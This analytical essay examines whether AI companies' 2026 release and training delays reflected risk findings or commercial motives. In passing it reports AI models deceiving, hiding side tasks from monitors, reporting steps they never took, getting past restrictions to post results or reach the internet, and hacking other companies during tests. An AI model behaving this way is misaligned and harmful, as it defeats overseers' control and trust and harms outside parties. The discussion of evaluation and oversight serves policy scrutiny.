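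OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and customers began to get access two days later. OpenAI had already spent weeks preparing for the designation, so the short gap does not show that it had no effect. By September, OpenAI also had stronger evidence. Its staff had tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During that testing, the model found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. In another test, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

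AISI later reported that Astra had solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, but no outside body has confirmed when OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests that the delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of hacking concerns. Four months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview for a similar reason instead of releasing it to the public, but OpenAI also paused parts of the development work.

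### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying GPT‑6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of concerns its own researchers had raised. The reported concerns were deception and a failure to stay reliably within authorised limits. The model's predecessor, GPT‑6 Astra, had been out for less than four weeks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with breaking the story.

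The problem was closely tied to persistence, which customers want because a model that keeps trying after a failed attempt finishes more tasks. Persistence can also lead a model to look for a way around a security restriction that blocks it. OpenAI therefore could not switch off a dangerous feature and sell the rest, as it could with advanced hacking help.

At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT‑6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation, so its decision applied to only one model. This is mild evidence that the test results mattered, since a general slowdown or a shortage of computing capacity would probably have held up both models. OpenAI also had less business to lose from the decision, because customers got a new model and those who wanted the strongest one could still use GPT‑6 Astra.

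Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" without saying what the bar was. She might have meant a measured rate of unauthorised behaviour, or the overall judgement of her staff. A wish to look careful does not explain why OpenAI would cancel a launch planned for the following month, although it made the announcement at a convenient time, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

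GPT‑6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra than they would have with an October launch of GPT‑6.1.

### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November, and some news reports conflated them. It had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Johnson described the public release as delayed by six weeks, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) apply that figure to the start of training. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model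 training by six weeks* likewise treats the postponed releases as a separate decision.

The pause in releases is the more relevant decision here, although Amodei mentioned it only as an example of costly delays his company had accepted. He wrote that the company had pushed back some launches, but he didn't name the models or their original dates. He also gave no end date for the pause, which is to last until the classifiers improve.

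Scripps News reports that Anthropic's releases in recent months included updates to the Mythos and Fable models. These updates are consistent with Amodei's statement that the pause was recent, but they make its length hard to estimate. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the pause.

Staff accounts provide some independent evidence. A week before Amodei's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the worries of more than two dozen sources. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, both companies had unreleased models significantly more capable than anything on sale. Several employees feared that their leaders would put commercial growth ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company could delay or withhold a release even at a commercial cost.

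These accounts support the claim that Anthropic had an unreleased model, but they do not establish that weak classifiers were the reason it was unreleased, because every model is unreleased for a while after training. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who may be able to check the reason directly.

### Google, Meta and the full list

There is much less evidence from other companies. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. It is unclear whether Google restricted access because the model posed a danger or because of a practical limit such as computing capacity.

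Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and the delay supported his argument that companies could manage the risks themselves. A month earlier, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company during a misconfigured security test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That incident may have been one of his concerns, but KTVU does not connect it to the delay.

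| Case | Finding | Rule invoked | What moved | For how long | Available meanwhile | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Need for more testing, fear of a race | None | Whole release | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | No Anthropic product | Mainly the company's account |
| GPT‑4 | Harmful answers in tests | None | Whole release | August 2022 to March 2023, partly for product work | ChatGPT, with an older model | Outside experts tested early versions |
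| Claude Mythos Preview | Can exploit major operating systems and browsers | None | General release, while partners had access | About 2 to 3.5 months | Weaker Claude models | US officials acted on the finding |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Critical hacking ability, after the Hugging Face break-in | Preparedness Framework | Date, and access to advanced hacking help | At most 4 weeks for the hacking finding | GPT‑5.6 | AISI confirms the ability, not the delay |
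| GPT‑6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised behaviour | An unspecified "bar" | Release stopped | GPT‑6.2 Astra followed about 7 weeks later | GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol | Press reports |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | Initial access | Unclear | Older Gemini models | Unclear |
| A Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Date | Unclear | Earlier Muse models | Unclear |
| New Claude models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | An unspecified "standard" | General release | Still in force on 30 November | Existing Claude models | Staff confirm that unreleased models exist |

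Only one of the 2026 cases was based on a published framework. In the other well-documented cases, people at the company used unpublished standards to decide that a model or its safeguards were not good enough. A study of the published frameworks alone would therefore underestimate how often risk findings affect releases.

Delays of this kind are still uncommon. Five American companies made 14 launches between January and mid-June 2026, and Mythos Preview is the only documented case from those months. Delays could be rare because most new models were no more dangerous than the ones before them, or because companies seldom let a risk finding delay or stop a release.

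### Stopped releases and narrowed ones

OpenAI stopped GPT‑6.1 Astra, and Anthropic stopped its new general releases in November. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra later than it might have and opened advanced security work to only a small group of testers.

A company loses less by limiting a release to partners than by stopping it. Partners can pay for the model, report its faults and tell others how good it is, and the company can still claim to have the best model. Anthropic may have gained commercially from the attention Mythos Preview attracted. A stopped release brings in no customers, so it is stronger evidence that a risk finding outweighed the company's wish to sell.

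But limiting a release is sometimes at least as careful as stopping it. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, giving it only to trusted security teams removes most of the risk and helps those teams find flaws before attackers do. Restricting access to trusted customers protects much less against a model that acts without permission, because the model can misbehave while they use it honestly.

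OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses roughly matched this difference. They restricted Mythos Preview and Astra's advanced security work because people might misuse them, and OpenAI withheld GPT‑6.1 Astra because of what the model itself might do. Anthropic's November pause is an exception, because it stopped general release altogether over misuse. Partners may also have had access to some of those models, and there are too few cases to establish a rule. Still, the rough match is some evidence that the findings contributed to the delays, because companies using them only as an excuse would have had less reason to fit their response to the danger.

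### Did the risk fall, or did the company stop waiting?

A company can end a delay because it has fixed the problem or because it has decided that it has waited long enough. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, says in the same article that he expects the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check its models' behaviour.

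The best evidence that a delay had reduced a risk would be the same test on the same model before and after the delay, with a pass mark set in advance. OpenAI published something close to this for Astra, but it compared Astra with an older model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. In tests that tried to get around the models' protections, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also gave both models extremely difficult hacking tasks with an opportunity to cheat. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none.

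These large differences do not show how much OpenAI achieved in August. The company attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so the model may have behaved almost as well on 6 August as it did on 3 September. A refusal rate for the August version would show how much refusals improved in the extra weeks. OpenAI also added monitoring and stronger restrictions during that time, which could have lowered the risk even if the model had not changed.

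Comparing Astra with Sol can also understate Astra's risk, because Astra is better at hacking and each request it wrongly accepts could do more damage. A model that accepts a fifth as many dangerous requests would still do twice as much harm in total if each one were ten times as harmful. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but its published figures are not enough to tell whether they do.

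Anthropic's delay with the Mythos models probably reduced the risk, partly through changes outside the company. Amodei says that many businesses used those months to strengthen their systems. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired, even if the model is as capable as ever. But the US government evidently thought the remaining risk was too high, since it ordered Fable 5 suspended three days after launch.

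Waiting also becomes less useful over time. Defenders can fix the easiest flaws to find in the first weeks, and later weeks probably add less. Meanwhile, other developers catch up. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM‑5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, keeping one model from the public protects fewer people. A rival's progress can therefore be a sound safety reason to end a delay, as well as a commercial one.

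The GPT‑6.1 Astra case ended with a different model, GPT‑6.2 Astra. The newer model may have met the standard that GPT‑6.1 missed, but its mixed test results do not show whether it did. To tell, an outsider would need both models' results on the test that GPT‑6.1 failed.

Anthropic's November pause comes closest to Toner's advice, because Amodei made its end depend on better classifiers, not a date. He did not publish the standard the classifiers have to meet. The pause will have served its stated purpose if Anthropic resumes general release with a classifier that blocks more attacks on the same test. But if the company resumes without giving any results, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it improved the classifier or lowered the standard.

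### Waiting while a rival moved ahead

If competition always outweighed risk findings, companies would wait only when they were comfortably ahead. Mythos Preview fits that pattern because Amodei believed Anthropic had a lead of several months, but the later delays fit it less well.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause in training, even though it was trying to regain ground from Anthropic. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT‑6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic then disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra. In each case, a company announced a pause or withheld a model while its main rival had a new model on sale or was publicly declining to slow down.

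Other pressures may have contributed to the August pause. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Freedman thought more researchers would have left without the pause. If a company delays a launch to keep researchers who take a risk finding seriously, it is responding to that finding indirectly.

The delays were also short. Mathur reports that Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, so a wait of four to seven weeks is expensive but rarely drops a company out of the leading group. The longest documented delay of 2026 was for the Mythos models, when Anthropic had the most room to wait. Risk findings have delayed releases by weeks when competition was strong, and by perhaps three months when it was weaker. No 2026 case so far shows a company waiting so long that it fell a full generation behind.

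## Could holding a model back also serve the company's competitive interests?

A company that delays a model for a few weeks loses some sales, but it may gain in other ways, such as by earning customers' trust or avoiding government intervention. If the gains exceed the lost sales, even a company with no interest in safety would wait. In that case, the delay would not show that a risk finding had outweighed competition.

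### What a company can gain by waiting

The most direct testimony is about recruitment. Amodei writes, without giving figures, that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this request but points out, also without figures, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice whatever their real reason for joining.

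The evidence about customers is mixed. Constantin reports that Amodei says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. A company that held back a model to please customers could therefore lose some of them.

Withholding a model can also attract publicity, because people are curious about something too dangerous to sell. Tech Trenches, a technology blog critical of Anthropic, traces the pattern to 2019, when OpenAI said GPT‑2, built by a research team Amodei led, was too dangerous to release in full. The blog argues that Anthropic's warnings this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

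Anthropic launches models so often that publishing a warning close to a launch is weak evidence of marketing. Tech Trenches counts a gap of ten days as close, and half of all days between 1 January and 16 June 2026 fell within ten days of an Anthropic launch. A warning published on a random day therefore had an even chance of looking like marketing, even without counting financing events.

A company that lacks the machines to train or serve a new model could blame safety for the wait. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing capacity than it has already ordered, but no public evidence connects a shortage to the company's autumn delays. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic is using the time to set up tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. A shortage would therefore be hard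 to distinguish from a security measure. It would help to know whether the machines reserved for training served paying customers in the meantime, because the delay would then have brought in revenue.

Holding a model back can help a company campaign for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. In November Amodei proposed mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can bear these costs much more easily than a developer still trying to reach the frontier. Amodei answers this kind of criticism by pointing to laws in California and New York whose provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such thresholds spare them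 the burden. The proposed wait might fall hardest on the leading company, since a rival that only catches up would not have a significantly more capable model.

Investors and regulators may also want reassurance. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The US government had already made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, so the company had reason to think visible caution might prevent another order. This gave Anthropic a motive to hold models back, but no public evidence shows that it caused a particular delay.

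### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe how market forces can spread safe practices. A company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry, and rivals copy the practices that win it staff and customers. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, and he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

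On this view, a company can profit from a delay and still be sincere about its reasons. Less careful rivals delay too because it is profitable. Concerns about risk and competitors can then both favour waiting, and even the executives might not know which was decisive.

In May 2025, Anthropic's safety framework still barred it from releasing a model without the required safeguards. The company said this rule gave it a commercial reason to build safeguards early, because late safeguards would delay a release and lose it customers, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. That month it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon, and it launched the model with stricter protections than any earlier one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had tried to prepare in advance to avoid affecting customers.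 The rule seems to have worked because Anthropic wanted to avoid losing business to a delay. Anthropic dropped the rule nine months later, so the incentive now depends on whether its executives would choose to hold a model back.

There is some evidence that companies copy each other. OpenAI matched Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators, and the White House accord that several AI companies signed that month recommended similar steps. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. OpenAI also paused training in August, before Anthropic's autumn delays, so either Anthropic followed OpenAI this time or both companies responded to the same dangers.

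Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI in order to lead by example, and so encourages rivals to race as well as to follow its example. He also considers Anthropic's standard far too low, so copying it would offer poor protection. Amodei concedes that leading by example still works, though less effectively, for a company that isn't in the lead. That makes it harder to use the strategy to justify staying in front.

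### What a delay can reveal

Careful and careless companies can both promise to be careful, because a promise requires almost no sacrifice. A costly signal distinguishes them because it requires a sacrifice that only one kind of company would make. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By the same reasoning, a delayed release is evidence of caution to the extent that a company indifferent to risk would not have accepted the delay.

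Suppose two companies find the same flaw in their models. Repairing it takes four weeks and costs each company $300 million in lost profit. One company is careful and would pay up to $250 million to spare other people the harm, while the other is indifferent and would pay nothing. Both would also gain something from the good publicity of making the repair.

| Gain from publicity | Indifferent company's result if it delays | Careful company's result, counting the harm avoided | Who delays? |
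|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$300 million | −$50 million | Neither |
| $100 million | −$200 million | +$50 million | Only the careful company |
| $350 million | +$50 million | +$300 million | Both |

When publicity is worth $100 million, only the careful company delays, so a delay shows which company is careful, even though that company would not have waited without the publicity. Amodei describes roughly this situation. When publicity is worth $350 million, both companies delay and repair the flaw. That is a good outcome for someone who cares only about this model, but the delay shows nothing about either company's motives or what it will do when nobody is watching.

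Outsiders rarely know these amounts, so they have to reason with probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or indifferent, and expects 80 percent of careful companies and 20 percent of indifferent ones to delay over such a flaw. A delay should then raise the observer's confidence that the company is careful from 50 to 80 percent. If publicity is so valuable that 60 percent of indifferent companies would delay, a delay should raise that confidence only to 57 percent.

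### A training delay, disclosed twice

Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to apply this reasoning to a real company. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a new frontier model. It said the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business because such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

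Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

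The two delays are probably the same one, and Tech Trenches treats them that way, though Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it. Both concern pretraining and were meant to protect the weights, and six weeks is more than a month. But Amodei also mentioned improving the model's alignment, which is not in the reported passage of the prospectus. The dates also raise doubt, because a training run planned for November was not yet late on 26 October. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic as having "recently" chosen the delay, which could mean the delay had not yet started. If more than a month had already passed by then, Anthropic either postponed the start twice or delayed two different runs.

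If the prospectus and the November essay describe the same delay, Anthropic did not invent it for the essay. The company had already disclosed it while raising money from investors, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk, which is good evidence that some delay took place. Anyone who read the prospectus could also have learned of the delay five weeks before Amodei made it his headline announcement.

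The two descriptions are compatible, since a delay can reduce revenue and improve security, but the difference in emphasis bears on whether Anthropic delayed to please investors. If Anthropic had expected investors to reward caution, it would have had good reason to present the delay as a strength before setting the share price. Instead, in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic played down in the prospectus how much it would pay for safety and said that slowing development had to be an industry-wide effort. Anthropic did not use the delay as a selling point, but it did present the share offering itself as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI.

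In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial". Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so it did more than make a public statement. However, smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

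The delay cost Anthropic little in current sales. It launched new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the listing, and starting a training run late mainly affects the following year's revenue. The separate pause in general releases could cost more, but its length is unknown.

The delay's stated purpose also makes it weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives. The model's weights are some of the company's most valuable property, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its development. Even a company that cared only about profit would spend some time protecting them. Protecting the weights also benefits the public, because criminals or a foreign government could misuse a stolen model without Anthropic's safeguards. Time spent on alignment is somewhat better evidence of concern for others, though customers also dislike models that ignore instructions.

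### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches gives a figure of about 7 percent, which is from that morning. The shares were also moving sharply for other reasons, so the rise alone doesn't show that the delay paid for itself.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
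| 25 November, lowest point of the day | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, opening price | $96.62 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

The shares had already gained about 11 percent on Friday 27 November. On Monday, shortly before Axios published its story on the essay, EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that they were up more than 3 percent before the market opened. MSCI, which compiles widely followed lists of shares, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at Monday's close. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that copy an index have to buy whatever joins it. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) also mentions a wider recovery in AI shares, and rates the training delay as neutral news. The price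 rose another 8.3 percent on 3 December, according to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), which attributes part of the jump to Anthropic's coming entry into another index.

If Anthropic had already disclosed the same delay in October, the price should have reflected it before Amodei's essay appeared. Investors who reacted to the essay would then have been reacting to other parts of it, such as the pause in releases or the proposals for new laws.

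The share price therefore cannot show whether the delay was commercially worthwhile. Monday's rise added more than $200 billion to Anthropic's market value. If the essay caused even one percent of that, shareholders gained over $2 billion. A six-week delay would cost between $300 million and $2.5 billion, based on rough weekly estimates from Anthropic's third-quarter results. So a very small effect on the company's reputation could cover most or all of the cost, and nobody could detect it in shares that move by 8 to 16 percent in a day.

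### The leaked draft bill

Some critics look for Anthropic's motives in its lobbying. On 16 October, Politico reported on a draft federal law that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37 pages became public three days later, according to Tech Trenches. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt to a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these included parts of a California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025.

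An Anthropic policy lead replied within days that the company would update the language on state laws. By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states could exceed. He also wanted the government to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Suppose a company is about to launch a powerful model even though its hacking classifier has failed a test. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could block the launch until the classifier works. Under the draft bill, the government could block it only by showing that a disaster was imminent, and a failed test might not be enough to show that.

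The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden smaller rivals. Replacing several sets of state rules with one federal law reduces paperwork for everyone, and a high bar for halting a model protects every developer. The draft fits better with the idea that Anthropic wanted few enforceable limits on its own launches. It also fits with the idea that lobbyists wrote what they thought Congress might pass and expected to negotiate from there.

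Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants than Amodei's essay, because the company wrote the draft for congressional staff and not for the public. That is a fair reason to give the draft weight, but Amodei has now taken a public position that opponents can quote if Anthropic lobbies for weaker rules again. He has not published any bill text, so the next draft Anthropic supports will be a better test of what the company wants than either document.

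### Critics and Amodei's reply

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf wrote in September, before the prospectus and the announced delays. Anthropic has since accepted some costs it could have avoided, but it still went public.

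His point about revision has some support, because Anthropic dropped its pledge to wait for adequate safeguards. The new commitments are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, but it calls the wait an experiment and decides for itself which research is exempt as safety work.

Amodei's fullest reply is his list of nine costly decisions, written in October after Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's response to the leak had avoided the central issue. Constantin reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better, but said he was proud of its record. The delay to the Mythos models is probably the best evidence on the list. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that it doesn't always, and that circumstances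 outsiders can't easily see sometimes force its decisions. Amodei chose the nine examples himself, so the list does not show how often Anthropic faced a similar choice and went ahead.

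## Is use inside the company held to the same test?

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 15 weeks by the time the public got a model as capable. A company that postpones a general release can still use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. It loses sales but keeps part of the competitive benefit. Part of the risk also begins with internal use, because a model can act without permission inside the company.

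### What a company gains before release

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's own software, according to Fudan University's summary of the company's figures. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but METR has since tried to measure progress directly. It estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports.

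METR estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times and thought about 80 percent of it came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The estimate covers Anthropic's use of AI in general, including models already on sale. Programmers at other companies can use those models too, whereas a model that Anthropic has held back helps mainly its own staff.

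A simple calculation shows how much a company keeps by using a model internally. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did. Researchers who go without it for w days do work that would have taken only w/s days with it, so they fall behind by

w · (1 − 1/s)

days. If the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a company that withholds it from everyone for 15 weeks loses two and a half weeks of research. If it withholds the model only from the public, it loses none.

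### What has to happen before staff get the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The August finding about Astra therefore affected work inside the company as well as the launch.

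OpenAI's November procedure requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Once the model passes the review, employees can connect it to more of the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour and on live monitoring. The written standard is the same as for a public release and leaves just as much to the reviewers' judgement.

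Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments in September 2025, but only for models that reach its thresholds for advanced machine learning research. A model that was very good at hacking but fell below those thresholds would not trigger this review.

Anthropic used to let staff use a new snapshot as soon as it looked ready in tests during training. It added the 24-hour review for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had grown so much. Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of tools in which Claude acts on its own, such as its coding assistant, and let only a small group use it. Specialists then ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, such as replaying a week of real coding requests from employees and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders read the combined recommendation before lifting the block.

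### What the 24-hour review missed

The reviewers found no evidence that the model had coherent harmful goals, and it refused to steal the weights. They also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. They recommended going ahead. Anthropic did not say which result would have kept the block in place.

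Anthropic later concluded that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Its automated tester simulated very long tasks poorly, and a small group could not reproduce the variety of real work. The one-day limit also encouraged reviewers to focus on obvious failures.

Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses during internal use. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour, which Anthropic saw only in earlier versions, appeared in fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses, so reviewers would have needed to read at least 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing it.

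A company has good reason to make limited internal use of a model before releasing it publicly, because it can find rare problems while few people depend on the model. But employees may also give the model access to systems that no customer can reach, where a rare failure could do more damage than the same failure in a customer's chat window. Anthropic came to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

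The review delayed wide internal use by a day, while the model's hacking ability probably delayed general release by two months or more. Some difference makes sense, because criminal misuse is a much smaller worry among employees than among the public. But a model's own unauthorised actions are at least as serious inside the company as outside it.

Anthropic did not publish an analysis of Mythos Preview's risks until April, six weeks after employees began using the model. When they began, the company's latest risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

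### Harm before release

OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff in 2026, according to its paper *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July that year. The model could work alone for very long periods, and about two months earlier OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the company had not anticipated in its tests. In one case it got past its restrictions and posted results on a public website, where other people used them before OpenAI could withdraw them.

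OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access some weeks before the announcement and had seen no serious evasion since. The risk finding changed who could use the model, though OpenAI gave no dates for the pause and graded the severity itself. No public release date changed, so the case would not appear in a list of launches.

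The July attack on Hugging Face happened even earlier in the process, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. According to Profile's Russian article *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, OpenAI attributed the attack to the recently released GPT‑5.6 Sol and an unnamed model still in development. The test copies were supposed to be isolated from the internet. One of the models was already public, so the attack is not purely a case of an unreleased model doing harm. But no decision about customers' access could have prevented it, because it took place during testing.

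Other companies had similar accidents. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May, according to KTVU. Rules on internal deployment might not cover such cases, because a model being tested may not yet be available to ordinary staff. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

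After the attack, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It assessed each workload before letting it resume, and many involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reports. Its existing products stayed on sale.

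In a similar case, Anthropic limited staff use of one model, as Amodei disclosed in November. He did not name the model or give dates. The delay was presumably longer than the 24 hours for Mythos Preview, since Johnson quotes him listing it among the company's "costly delays".

### Later training and a two-week wait

The other two measures Amodei announced in November are the delay to pretraining and a limit on how soon new models can help build better ones. Both apply before a release date is set.

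Anthropic used part of the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. It is also replacing outside software with its own and checking whether new training methods would make models harder to monitor. Of these measures, only delaying the start of training can prevent a model from existing before its protections are ready. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the company never sells the model.

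The second measure is a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and starting capability research, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Work on safety, security and alignment can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, Business Today reports. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems that then do the same, faster each time.

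The law Amodei proposes would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it. He said that Anthropic may lengthen its own, shorter wait, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove the main competitive reason to keep the wait short.

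The earlier formula shows what one wait would cost a company, depending on how much faster the new model makes its research.

| Research speed with the new model | Setback from 14 days | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Waiting to use a new model inside the company delays research only slightly when new models help only a little. The more they help, the closer the delay gets to the full length of the wait, so waiting slows research most when self-improvement is fastest.

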